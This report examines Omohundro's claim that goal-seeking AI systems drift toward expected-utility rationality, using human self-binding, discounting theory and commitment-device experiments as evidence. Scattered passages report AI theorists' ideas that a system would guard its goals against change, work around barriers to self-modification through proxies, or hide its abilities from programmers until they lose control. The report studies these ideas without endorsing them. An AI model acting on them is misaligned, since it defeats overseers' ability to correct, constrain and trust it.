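# Human self-binding and self-improvement as evidence about the drive toward rationality

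## The claimed drive toward rationality and why humans test it

The drive toward rationality is the claimed tendency of a capable goal-seeking system to change itself until it acts as an expected-utility maximizer, unless something prevents it. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose choices can be described as picking the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company Self-Aware Systems was trying to build self-improving AI, argued for this tendency in 2007 and 2008. He meant the claim to hold for any starting design, including neural networks, theorem provers and evolved programs. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement leads all such systems to converge on the kind of agent described in John von Neumann's work on economics.

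Omohundro had no self-improving machines of this kind to observe, because they were still a research aim at the time. Humans, though, are goal-seekers with a long history of trying to change themselves. They have preferences that conflict, and they know about some of the conflicts. A common one is time inconsistency, which means preferring one plan in advance and another when the moment comes, with no new information. For example, a dieter decides on Monday to refuse cake all week, then eats it on Thursday. People respond by locking up their savings, taking drugs that blunt a craving, training their judgment and writing constitutions, but they remain inconsistent. Omohundro and his critics have both cited humans as evidence, for opposite conclusions.

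### Omohundro's argument

The argument begins with why a system would change itself. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk from March 2008, defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. For a powerful enough system, those actions include changes to its own software or hardware, which can keep helping long after they are made. For example, a chess program that finds a faster search method improves its play in every later game rather than on a single move. Omohundro (2013) restated the point in *Rational agents have universal drives*, arguing that an improvement uses resources once but benefits the system for the rest of its lifetime, so an early improvement brings more benefit than a late one.

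Because these changes are permanent, one that slightly altered the system's goals would misdirect everything it did afterwards. Omohundro therefore expects a self-improving system to study itself closely before changing anything, make its goals explicit, and protect them from alteration. He allows a few exceptions, one of which looks much like human self-binding. In a conflict, a system may gain by giving itself a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms its other interests, and by showing the other side that it has this desire, because its threat to retaliate then becomes credible. Omohundro credits this example to Carl Shulman.

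So far this gives a reason for faster code and better memory. To reach rationality in the economist's sense Omohundro needs a further claim, about waste, and that claim rests on the theory of expected utility. The theory gives an agent a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it, and a set of probabilities *p*, which encode its beliefs. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all possible outcomes *o*, of probability times utility:

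EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, then updates its probabilities based on what happens. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) gives the everyday example of a driver choosing between two Californian freeways. Suppose the driver cares only about minutes lost, Highway 101 takes 30 minutes with probability 0.7 and 60 with probability 0.3, and Highway 280 always takes 40. The expected time is 39 minutes on Highway 101 and 40 on Highway 280, so an expected-utility maximizer takes Highway 101. An agent is coherent when its preferences and choices fit together, as this driver's do.

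An agent with incoherent preferences can lose resources and get nothing in return. Omohundro's example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign Memphis a higher number than New York, New York a higher number than Chicago, and Chicago a higher number than Memphis. In the 2008 talk, the agent drives in circles and wastes time and energy. Suppose instead that the agent starts in Chicago and each move costs one dollar, little enough that it still prefers moving to staying put. It goes to New York, then Memphis, then back to Chicago, where it is three dollars poorer and has the same reason to set off again. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together return it to its starting position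 with less money. An agent that looked ahead might refuse the first move, but only by acting against one of its own preferences.

Beliefs can also cost an agent money. Omohundro mentions "Dutch bets", sets of wagers that an agent willingly accepts but that lose it money however events turn out. For example, a bettor who gives each horse in a two-horse race a 60 percent chance of winning will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the first horse wins, and 60 cents for the matching ticket on the second. He spends $1.20 and collects one dollar, so he loses 20 cents whichever horse wins.

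How far these examples generalize is disputed. Omohundro presents the expected utility theorem, developed by von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, as proof that any agent that does not maximize expected utility is open to exploitation. The original theorem instead starts from axioms about preference and derives expected utility maximization from them. Omohundro acknowledged this in the Summit talk. He explained that he had rebuilt the argument on vulnerabilities because a system that evolved in some complicated way need not obey anyone's axioms, but does suffer the consequences of breaking them. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, denies that any theorem shows that every agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy (one that some other available strategy beats). The objection does not affect the circle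 of cities example, where the loss follows from simple arithmetic. But a system could perhaps repair every flaw that harms it and still not be an expected utility maximizer. This matters less for human beings, since most of the inconsistencies that people complain about do harm them by their own account.

Omohundro argues that incoherence can be both wasteful and common because the usual corrective forces work only on flaws that something is currently exploiting. Rivals in a market have an incentive to find a trader's irrationalities and take money from him, and competing species play the same role in evolution. A flaw that no rival exploits, in a situation that never comes up, does no harm and persists. He gives the example of a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a competitor and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Had the species evolved among shiny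 bumpers, males that ignored them would have had more offspring. He explains human irrationality in the same way, and says that researchers always find it in situations that seldom arose during human evolution. That "always" is hard to accept, because the temptations to put off an unpleasant task and to take an immediate pleasure are surely not modern.

A system that examines its own design can look for vulnerabilities that no rival has found yet and remove them in advance. Omohundro argues that such a system has an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". By 2013 he was describing the end point as a close approximation to the best behaviour possible with the system's resources, with more resources bringing it closer. By "drive" he means a tendency that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts it. His claim therefore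 allows for a goal-seeker that keeps an inconsistency because repairing it would take too many resources. A goal-seeker would count against the claim if it kept a harmful inconsistency that it knew it could repair with few resources and had no reason to leave alone.

### Humans as support and as counterexample

Omohundro told the Summit audience that economists' *Homo economicus* is not a very good model of human behaviour and will describe AI systems much better. But he also uses people as evidence for his claims about AI. In the 2008 talk, he argues that nobody should hope to stop an intelligent system from improving itself, because it will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If it cannot rewrite its own code, it may build a proxy to run the modified computations instead. He calls self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and gives the example of the human self-improvement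 industry, which he puts at $8 billion. In the accompanying paper, Omohundro (2008) concedes that people do not understand their own mental "machine code" and can do little to change their hardware. He then lists what they use anyway to improve themselves: cognitive behavioural therapy, neuro-linguistic programming (a self-help method built on language and imagery), hypnosis, drugs and exercise.

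The $8 billion is weak evidence of a drive toward rationality. It shows that many people will pay for a chance to change, but not what they want to become. Someone who buys a course in confidence or a book on getting rich wants a better life, and may finish with preferences as inconsistent as before. Sales also measure attempts rather than successes, and a reader who buys a new self-help book every year has more likely failed repeatedly than succeeded repeatedly. Still, the paper's concession makes humans a better test than they first seem. If intelligent systems work around barriers to self-change, as Omohundro holds, then large numbers of people should be looking for ways around their inability to change their own machinery directly.

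Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) turned the human example against Omohundro in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a study of how to judge forecasts about AI. They divide his thesis into a weak version, that a generic AI design could end up with the drives he describes, and a strong version, that it very likely would. They accept the weak version as nearly certain, because each change along the way makes the system better at its goal and so is consistent with its original programming. They argue that the strong version needs extra assumptions, and they use humans to identify them.

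Armstrong and colleagues start from other writers' argument that an AI could have any motivation that a human has. If so, and if the drives come with almost any motivation, humans should show the drives. Armstrong and colleagues think that humans do not. People are not expected-utility maximizers. Financial traders may come closest, but they try to maximize expected money, and only at work. People do not often try to become more rational, and some avoid it on purpose, like the Puritan minister John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made a person fitter to serve Satan. Others give up cognitive ability for other pleasures (they cite a medical study of alcoholism and brain shrinkage), and many reject high-powered careers. Omohundro counts the people who want to improve themselves as evidence for his thesis. Armstrong and colleagues reply that he should then count the people who don't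 want to as evidence against it, or else as a sign that his idea of self-improvement is too narrow.

From this they extract a hidden assumption in the strong thesis, in the form of an either-or. Either generic superintelligent AIs would have different motivations from a significant part of the human race, or generic humans raised to superintelligence would develop the drives. Each half rescues Omohundro in its own way. On the first, human indifference to coherence is real but tells us little about machines. On the second, the indifference is only apparent, and more power would bring the motive out. Armstrong and colleagues find the assumption potentially plausible and observe that Omohundro offers no real evidence for it. (They also give reasons why an agent might judge full rationality dangerous or not worth having.)

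Armstrong also posted the passage on the forum LessWrong, as *AI prediction case study 5*, and the comments there contain the most direct replies. One commenter objected that Omohundro never said that humans maximize expected dollars. A person who declines a high-powered career may want other things more, and a utility maximizer would act on that preference too. The same commenter read the lack of interest in self-improvement as a sensible response to constraints that hardly any AI would share. Learning takes time that people could spend on other things, life is short and its productive part shorter, and nearly everyone discounts the future heavily, at rates rarely below 5 percent a year and often in double digits. For example, an improvement that saves five hours a year forever is worth 100 hours today at a discount rate of 5 percent, and about 33 at 15 percent. If it takes 60 hours to learn,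 it is worth learning only at the lower rate.

A second commenter accepted the point about careers but still argued that someone who trades away cognition for enjoyment must not value rationality much. The reply was that rationality, in Omohundro's scheme, is an instrumental good, worth having for what it brings, so trading it for something wanted for its own sake is a normal way to use it. Similarly, spending money on a trip to Tahiti does not show that the traveller wasn't earning it to spend on what he wanted.

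These replies succeed against the particular examples, since a drinker and a contented part-time worker may both be coherent. But if a commenter may redescribe every failure to self-improve as a worthwhile trade, then no human behaviour could count as evidence for or against the drive, the $8 billion included. Similarly, Armstrong and colleagues note that any sequence of decisions fits some utility function, perhaps a very strange one, so calling an agent an expected-utility maximizer is by itself uninformative. The discounting reply also assumes that people discount at a steady rate, such as 15 percent, which would make them impatient but not inconsistent. People often put extra weight on the present, however, and then reverse their own plans when the time comes to act, which is one of the inconsistencies that a drive toward rationality ought to remove.

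The better human cases, then, are people whose own choices conflict and who recognize the conflict as a fault. They include smokers who want to quit, but not drinkers who are happy to drink.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

There are at least three possible explanations for why people with such conflicts stay inconsistent. Their names and the scheme built on them are new to this report, and neither Omohundro nor his critics use them.

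The no-drive explanation is that humans stay inconsistent because knowing of an inconsistency gives a goal-seeker little motive to remove it. People want health, money and company, and care little about coherence for its own sake. If this is right, Omohundro's claim is doubtful for any system whose motives resemble human ones, unless the first half of the either-or holds.

According to the weak-means explanation, humans have the motive but stay inconsistent because they can hardly modify themselves. Self-modification means changing one's own preferences, beliefs or decision procedure, rather than the options one will face. A person who leaves his wallet at home removes the option to spend, but he cannot edit the craving itself. This explanation fits the second alternative, and if it is right, persistent human inconsistency is no objection to the claim about machines.

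According to the limited-worth explanation, humans have the motive and some of the means to become more consistent, but stop when further consistency isn't worth the resources it takes. The LessWrong commenter's remarks about short lives and the effort of learning fit this explanation, as does Omohundro's own condition about expense. The drive would then be real but would normally stop well short of full coherence, at a point that depends on the resources required.

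Four observations help to tell these apart.

| Observation | No-drive | Weak-means | Limited-worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people who learn of an inconsistency try to remove it? | Seldom, unless some other goal requires it | Often, and many of the attempts fail | Yes where it costs them much, no where it costs little |
| Does the change go toward coherence? | In no particular direction | In aim yes, in result only partly | Yes, on the expensive inconsistencies |
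| Do attempts multiply when means become cheap and effective? | Hardly | Strongly, and they keep growing as means improve | They rise, then level off |
| Where do attempts stop? | Wherever the other goal is met | At the limit of the means, with people still wanting more | Where the next repair is not worth its price, with people content to leave the rest |

The first row applies only to people who learn of the inconsistency. Someone who sincerely expects to start the diet tomorrow sees nothing to fix, so his inaction is evidence about his self-knowledge but says little about his motives. In the second row, the no-drive explanation predicts something closer to indifference to coherence than to movement away from it. A person would give up one inconsistency and pick up another as long as life got better.

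Weak means and limited worth are the hardest explanations to separate, because a tool that seldom works is also less worth using. Either could explain why a person refuses a treatment with a one-in-twenty chance of success. Their predictions differ in the third and fourth rows. If people have an effective tool that takes little money or effort, the weak-means explanation predicts that they will use it and go on to the next flaw, while the limited-worth explanation predicts that they will fix what hurts and then lose interest. One explanation need not cover every case. Addiction may persist because people lack effective ways to stop, while a slightly inconsistent taste in restaurants may persist because fixing it isn't worth an afternoon's effort.

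Failed attempts at self-improvement don't count against the drive toward rationality, because trying is evidence about motive and the result is evidence about ability. A smoker on his tenth try at quitting almost certainly wants to end the conflict between his craving and his wish to quit, but lacks the power to do so. A smoker who wishes he did not smoke, but doesn't try an easy method he believes would work, would be much better evidence against the drive. People do not attempt what they expect to fail at, however, so a low rate of trying with bad tools may only reflect good judgment about the tools.

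## What a person who foresees their own inconsistency wants

A person who knows on Sunday that she will drop her plan on Monday can try to make herself keep it, give it up in advance, or hope she keeps it anyway. Economists have a fairly simple theory of which she has reason to do. It begins with how people weigh the present against the future, because most ways of weighing them make plans unstable.

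### Discounting and the stability of plans

To discount is to give a future benefit or cost less weight than a present one. Economists usually assume exponential discounting, which multiplies anything *t* days away by δ^*t*, where δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1. With a δ of 0.9, a reward worth 10 today counts for 9 if it comes tomorrow and 8.1 if it comes the day after. Each further day reduces the value by the same proportion, so the passage of time alone gives a person no reason to change her plans. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) prove this in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*. Suppose a person will have to choose between *X* tomorrow and *Y* the day after. Today she prefers *X* if δ*X* > δ²*Y*. Tomorrow she will prefer *X* if *X* > δ*Y*, which is the same condition with both sides divided by δ.

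*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) considers a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over a period and may reconsider at any moment. If the weight on a future pleasure depends on how far off it is, the consumer can count on keeping to the original plan only when that weight shrinks at a constant rate, which is called exponential discounting. Strotz supposed that most people are born discounting in some other way. Paul Samuelson, who proposed the exponential form in 1937, had stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary.

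Experiments suggest that people put extra weight on the present. Laibson's 2018 lecture *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* describes two. In one, 74 percent of people choosing a snack for next week picked fruit, while 70 percent of people choosing a snack to eat at once picked chocolate. In the other, very thirsty people chose between some juice and twice as much five minutes later. When the smaller amount was available immediately, 60 percent took it, but only 30 percent did when it was 20 minutes away. The extra wait was five minutes in both cases, so an exponential discounter would have chosen the same way each time.

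Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, also called beta-delta discounting, reproduces this pattern with one extra number. It multiplies everything after the present by a factor β (beta) below 1:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here uₜ is the pleasure or cost on day *t*, and Uₜ is the value of the whole stream as the person sees it on that day. When she compares two future days, β applies to both and cancels out, so she is as patient as an exponential discounter. Once the nearer day arrives, β no longer applies to it, so it counts for more. This extra weight on the present is called present bias.

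A person with a β of one half and a δ of 1 is thinking of exercising on Monday. The session causes 6 units of discomfort that day and brings 8 units of well-being the day after. On Sunday both are in the future, so she halves both, and the session is worth ½ × (8 − 6) = +1. She plans to go. On Monday she has learned nothing new about exercise, but the discomfort now counts in full while the benefit still counts for half, so the session is worth 4 − 6 = −2 and she stays at home.

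A β of one half is easy to calculate with, but it represents a severe present bias. Laibson cites an experiment with work tasks that put β at about 0.93. Someone with that β would exercise on Monday, because 0.93 × 8 is about 7.4, which is more than 6. This plan fails only if β is below 0.75, and a mild present bias overturns only plans whose benefits barely outweigh the effort they take. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a similar general result for artificial agents. If an agent's weights change only slightly from one date to the next, its later changes of plan lose little value by its original standard.

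### Naive and sophisticated people

What the exerciser does on Sunday depends on whether she foresees Monday's choice. A naive person expects to exercise on Monday, and on Monday she expects to exercise on Tuesday. A sophisticated person knows she will stay at home, and a partially naive person foresees some of her present bias but not all of it. People seem to see present bias more easily in others. In an online experiment that Laibson reports, participants had an estimated β of 0.82. They put other people's β at 0.87 and their own at 1.03, so they expected no present bias in themselves.

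Naivety can lead to large losses. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the current step and the next one. At each step it can collect a reward or wait for a slightly larger one (first 1/2, then 2/3, and so on). It always plans to collect at the next step, but when it gets there it prefers to wait once more, so it never collects anything.

A naive person expects to keep to her plan anyway, so only a sophisticated person wants a commitment device. On Sunday the sophisticated person values the Monday session at +1 but expects to get 0, so she would give up as much as 1 that day for an arrangement that forced her to go. Strotz calls this precommitment, and it includes both removing future options and attaching a penalty to them. His examples include Christmas clubs, which are savings plans that people join despite low rates of return, and his own choice to receive his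 salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest from being paid sooner.

A penalty for failing can cost a person less than a fee. *Commitment*, a chapter of Jason Collins's online text on behavioural economics, illustrates this with stickK, a website where people stake money on a goal and lose it if they fail. Suppose the exerciser agrees on Sunday to a fine of 5, due on Tuesday if she stays at home. On Monday she gives the future fine half its weight, so staying at home is worth −2.5 to her, which is worse than the −2 of exercising. She therefore exercises and never pays the fine. If she is certain of this on Sunday, the stake costs her nothing, but uncertainty about Monday, such as the chance of falling ill, would change the calculation. Strotz thought that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities was the reason people did not precommit more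 often.

Someone who cannot bind herself can still follow Strotz's other strategy, consistent planning. She rules out every plan she would not carry out and picks the best of the rest. The exerciser then plans on Sunday to stay at home on Monday, and does. Strotz believed that parents and social pressure teach most people to plan this way, and that in some people the training also changes their tastes.

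Foresight can even leave a person worse off if she has no way to bind herself, as another example in *Commitment* shows. A person with the same β and δ has time to see one film. An adequate film, worth 6, is showing today, a good one, worth 10, next week, and a great one, worth 16, the week after. If she is naive, she plans to wait for the great film, because half of 16 is more than 6, but next week she sees the good one, because 10 is now more than half of 16. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would never hold out for the great film. She compares 6 today with half of 10 and sees the adequate film, so she ends up with 6 when the naive person gets 10. She would buy a non-refundable ticket to the great film, because it would commit her to waiting.

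### Ulysses and the missing referee

The economist Thomas Schelling described the same conflict mostly without discount rates. In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), he recalls a film about an Antarctic expedition that made him resolve, as a boy, to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made that decision at bedtime, when he was warm. When he woke cold in the night, he cursed the boy who had made it and resolved to put the blanket back the next day, but at the next bedtime he was warm again and made the same decision. Schelling doubted that impatience could explain such cases. Someone who scratches his hives, knowing he will soon regret it, would need a discount rate of 100 percent per hour or per minute, which compounds to an absurd annual rate. Beta-delta discounting partly answers this objection, because β applies only once and does not compound.

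People's tastes can change during the day without putting them in conflict with themselves. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) gives the example of a hotel guest who expects to want to watch a film tonight. Normally he makes sure that his room has a television, but if he wants to stop himself from watching, the same expectation leads him to ask for a room without one. When he plans in the normal way, he acts as if a referee treated all his passing moods evenhandedly. Schelling argues that in cases of self-command, different selves take turns in charge, each with strong views about what the others should do, and there is no referee between them. The person is therefore more like a small group than the single consumer described in textbooks.

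The standard example is the story of Homer's Ulysses, and the philosopher Jon Elster named his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens* after it. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without being lured to his death. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to add more rope if he begs to be released. The rope removes an option without changing his preferences, so while the Sirens sing, he wants to go to them as much as he would have without it.

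The order to add more rope is essential, as the exercise example shows. The exerciser would pay up to 1 on Sunday to bind herself and up to 2 on Monday to be released. A trader who sold her the binding and then, unexpectedly, the release could take almost 3 from her and leave her at home on Monday, where she would have been without either trade. This is a money pump, although she would not buy the binding if she knew that the release would be for sale. The law is little help because, as Schelling points out, nobody can make a legally binding promise to himself, since the person who receives a promise can always cancel it. A residential weight-loss clinic in America cannot legally hold a client who asks to leave, even if he begged it beforehand not to let him go.

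Deciding which of the two preferences should win is harder. According to Schelling, Elster proposed that usually only one self plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which is a reason to treat the planner as the authentic self. Schelling was less confident, and considers Captain Ahab in the film of *Moby Dick*, who is held down by his shipmates and pleads with them not to burn his wound closed. At first Schelling thought that in Ahab's place he would thank them afterwards. Then he noticed that he was judging this while in no pain, and concluded that he was taking sides. The same doubt applies to any account of self-binding whose writer is not in the state being judged, such as drunkenness, sleepiness or hunger.

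### Obedience is different from consistency

On Sunday, the exerciser wants Monday's choice to follow Sunday's preferences, which is different from wanting to be consistent. She could be consistent without any device, either by planning on Sunday to stay at home or by going on Monday because she had planned to. But on Sunday she judges staying at home to be worse than going by 1, and on Monday she judges going to be worse than staying at home by 2.

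The difference is clearest if she can change her preferences directly. Suppose that she can exercise every day, with the same costs and benefits, and that on Monday she gets one free chance to rewrite her preferences permanently. On Monday, she gives that day a weight of 1 and every later day a weight of one half. She wants her later selves to keep those weights, so she writes them in. On Tuesday, she still gives Tuesday and Wednesday equal weight, so the session is worth +1 to her and she goes. She does the same every day after that. But Monday's session is still worth −2 to her, so she skips it. If the chance had come on Sunday, she would have skipped Sunday's session and gone on Monday.

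| Day of the rewrite | Sunday | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | skips | exercises | exercises | exercises |
| Monday | skips | skips | exercises | exercises |
| Tuesday | skips | skips | skips | exercises |
| Never | skips | skips | skips | skips |

Every rewrite makes her plans stable from that day on but exempts the day she makes it. Strotz noticed the same pattern in ordinary resolutions, which often begin "I resolve, starting next …". He added that the US Army used to offer volunteers a period of leave starting on the day they enlisted, which suited men who wanted army discipline to start later.

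Strotz also distinguished between looking forward to champagne on 26 September because the date is near and looking forward to it because it is his birthday. The weight he gives the date for being near changes as it approaches, but the weight he gives it for being his birthday does not. The Monday rewrite converts the first kind of weight into the second. Her extra weight on "today" would have moved to each new day, but after the rewrite it stays on one particular Monday, which is soon over.

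Almost any preferences can be made stable in this way. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's plans are stable in every environment exactly when the relative weights it gives to future days stay the same as time passes. Those weights can be almost anything. For example, an agent that always cared three times as much about Thursdays as about other days would never change its plans.

### Artificial agents and the claim about self-modification

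Miller and Yampolskiy apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with general abilities at or above the human level. They object to inferring that an AGI would keep to its plans because it would be rational, an inference they think other theorists make without noticing. Economists call an agent rational if it can rank any two options, its rankings are not circular, and it takes the action it most prefers. An agent can meet these conditions on both Monday and Tuesday even if its rankings change in between, much as two people can disagree without either being irrational.

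Miller and Yampolskiy are right about the economists' definition, but Omohundro's argument requires more than that definition does. An expected-utility maximizer has one fixed scale, and an agent whose scale shifts every day can lose money to a trader who sells it bindings and releases. Omohundro could accept everything they say about rationality at a single moment and still expect the agent to want to repair itself. Miller and Yampolskiy also claim that if an AGI's utility function emerged unpredictably from its code, it would "almost certainly" be time-inconsistent, because most discount functions are. But exponential discounting, which is time-consistent, could be rare among all possible functions without being rare among those a design process would produce. Their other suggestion, that an AGI might become inconsistent by adopting human preferences, is more plausible.

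Omohundro expected a system to protect its utility function from change, except in cases such as making a threat credible. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) extends that exception to bargaining, promising and resisting blackmail. Miller and Yampolskiy also apply it within a single agent. If an agent has time-inconsistent preferences, its future selves are in some sense other agents, and it may rewrite its utility function to change how they behave. If it were content with their different choices, its present utility function would already include those choices and there would be no conflict.

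In their example, the agent gives a reward *t* days away a weight of 1/(1 + *t*), which is one half at one day and one third at two. On Tuesday it will choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 8 and 10 and wants to wait, but on Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15 and takes the 16. They propose that the agent rewrite itself to use a weight of 1/(1 + *t* + *m*), where *m* is the number of days since the rewrite. If it does this on Monday, the two options are still worth 8 and 10 on Tuesday, and it waits. If it does this on Tuesday, just before choosing, *m* is 0 and it takes the 16.

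With this formula, the date of the rewrite still affects the agent's choices long afterwards. Suppose the agent can have 16 today or 20 tomorrow. If it rewrote itself five days ago, it will wait, because 20/7 is more than 16/6. If it rewrote itself yesterday, it will take the 16, because 16/2 is more than 20/3.

Miller and Yampolskiy also give reasons an agent might not change its utility function. It might be unable to, or might dislike doing so. It might want to hide its abilities from its programmers until they could no longer control it. It might be too busy, since a delay of even a few nanoseconds would put some of an expanding universe's resources out of reach. It might lack a reliable measure of elapsed time, because clocks run at different rates near a black hole or close to the speed of light. Or it might not need the change, because it could bind its future self instead. One method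 they suggest is to reduce the future self's intelligence or information, so that it defers to a plan made when it was more capable. They admit that this is dangerous, since a less capable self may also make worse decisions.

The theory supports part of Omohundro's claim. As he argues, an agent that foresees its own reversals has a reason to end them, because it wants its present goals to govern what it does later. If it can rewrite itself easily and has no special reason to hold back, it should end up with one fixed scale of preferences. But that scale will be whichever one it had when it rewrote itself. The argument therefore predicts stability from then on, but gives no reason to expect patience, prudence or any other particular preferences.

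When a person buys a commitment device, she shows that she wants to control a later choice, as Omohundro's argument would predict of a goal-seeker that cannot edit its own preferences. The purchase does not show that she values consistency for its own sake, or even that her preferences would have reversed. Gul and Pesendorfer explain the experimental results with a model in which people's preferences are consistent over time but resisting temptation is unpleasant. Someone like this might pay to keep cake out of the house even if she would never have eaten it, because refusing it every evening is tiresome. A person who does not buy a commitment device may simply not foresee that her preferences will change.

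## Field experiments with commitment devices

Since the early 2000s, economists have offered commitment devices to students, bank clients, smokers, typists and rickshaw drivers to see how many accept them and whether their behaviour changes.

These experiments measure both take-up (the share of people offered a device who accept it) and the intention-to-treat effect (the average effect on everyone offered it, including those who refused). Comparing people who accept a device with people who refuse it would be misleading, because smokers who sign a contract to quit, for example, are probably already keener to quit. Researchers therefore choose at random who receives the offer, and compare everyone who received it with everyone who did not. Including the people who refused dilutes the effect. If a quarter of people accept a device that adds $100 to each of their savings, and it does nothing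 for the rest, the average effect is $25.

Commitment devices differ in what happens to someone who breaks the plan. A hard device takes her money or blocks her access to something. With a soft device, such as a label, a promise or a reminder, she feels at most some disappointment in herself.

In an early and influential experiment in 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch let MBA students set binding deadlines for their own class assignments, and 37 of the 51 students did so, according to Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010). The deadlines improved the students' work, although the students did not always choose the best dates. Ariely and Wertenbroch also paid students up to $10 to proofread texts over three weeks, and found that students did better when they could set themselves intermediate deadlines. However, *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) cites a 2009 experiment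 in which Burger, Charness and Lynham paid students to study and found that deadlines lowered performance. The researchers imposed those deadlines, so the experiment was not a replication. A class of 51 and payments of up to $10 are a small basis for conclusions about savings or addiction.

### Savings and cigarettes

The Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao, took part in two larger experiments. The savings experiment, reported in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, used an account the three had designed, which barred withdrawals until clients reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. The bank made exceptions only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so clients earned nothing extra for accepting the restriction. Nearly half of those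 who opened one were saving for a celebration, such as Christmas or the local fiesta, which families often pay for with expensive loans from moneylenders.

Ashraf and colleagues surveyed 1,777 current and former clients in 2003. They randomly assigned some to be offered the account, some to receive a visit encouraging ordinary saving, and the rest to no contact. Bank staff offered the account to 710 people, and 202 of them (28 percent) opened one. A year later, average savings in the group assigned to the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the no-contact group, or 82 percent of the average starting balance.

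This estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Ashraf and colleagues also could not distinguish the average effect of the account from that of the encouraging visit. The evidence is stronger for whether people increased their savings at all, a measure that a few large savers cannot distort. People assigned to the account were 10 percentage points more likely to do so than the group without contact, and about 6 points more likely than people who only had a visit.

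Half of the accounts never grew beyond the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos. If the average gain came from money in the new accounts, it came from about 100 savers among the 842 people assigned to the offer. Those savers seem to have liked the restriction. Of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date within the year, clients withdrew the money from only one, although people with the largest balances could have earned more interest elsewhere. Clients may have left their money in place to renew the commitment or simply out of inertia. Twelve months is also a short period on which to base Ashraf and colleagues' claim that the change was lasting.

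The survey asked people to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one in a month, and then between the same rewards in six and seven months. Women who were impatient now but patient about the future, as present bias predicts, were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open an account. For men the difference was 5 points and could easily be due to chance. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that women in the region, who usually manage the household's money, may be more aware of the problem and more motivated to solve it.

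But Giné and colleagues point out that people may also open a locked account to keep money from a spouse or other relatives. Married women were, if anything, less likely than single women to open an account, which counts against wives hiding money from their husbands. However, most single women in the region live with their extended families and may have wanted to hide money from them.

Relatives are less likely to explain the bank's other experiment, which tested a contract to stop smoking. Bank staff approached people in the street, recruited 2,000 smokers and offered the contract to 781 of them. A smoker who signed deposited at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and the staff encouraged him to add his usual cigarette money each week. He could not withdraw anything for six months. He then took a urine test for nicotine, and either got all his money back without interest or lost it all to charity.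 By the end the average client had deposited about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

Only 83 people signed, or 11 percent. That is closer to the 18 percent of smokers offered the contract who wanted to stop now than to the 73 percent who wanted to stop at some point in their lives. It is also similar to the demand for other aids, as Giné and colleagues cite a survey in which 17 percent of American smokers had used nicotine patches, gum or similar products in the past year. Many of the smokers were also already binding themselves without a bank's help, since 57 percent said they tried to avoid places that made them want to smoke. That figure was 66 percent among those who signed and 51 percent among those who refused, as one would expect if people who foresee their cravings are more interested in a commitment device.

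After six months, the people offered the contract were 3.3 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, depending on how one treats people who never took it. Smokers knew the test date weeks ahead and could pass after a few days without cigarettes, so Giné and colleagues rely more on a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake any longer. The pass rate was then 3.4 to 5.7 points higher among those offered the contract than in the control group, where it was roughly 9 to 15 percent. Of the people who had signed, 66 percent failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. They had deposited about 280 pesos on average, compared with 1,080 for those who passed.

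The contract itself probably did not cause all of the difference at twelve months. In the last and largest round of recruitment, about 59 of the 515 people offered the contract passed the surprise test, counting everyone who missed it as a smoker. At the control group's rate, about 44 would have passed, so the offer seems to have produced 15 extra quitters. But only nine of the 59 had signed. Even if none of those nine would have quit without the contract, the other six extra quitters had no money at stake. Giné and colleagues suggest that the offer may have made quitting seem more desirable or more feasible. The difference could also be due to chance, since in this round it falls just short of significance at the 10 percent level.

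Most of the people who signed also received weekly visits from a bank employee who collected their deposits. Take-up was 12 percent among people offered these visits, but only 4 percent among those who would have had to go to a branch. The visits saved clients a trip, but also meant that someone asked them every week for the money they would have spent on cigarettes. According to *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the contact.

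### Choosing to be paid less

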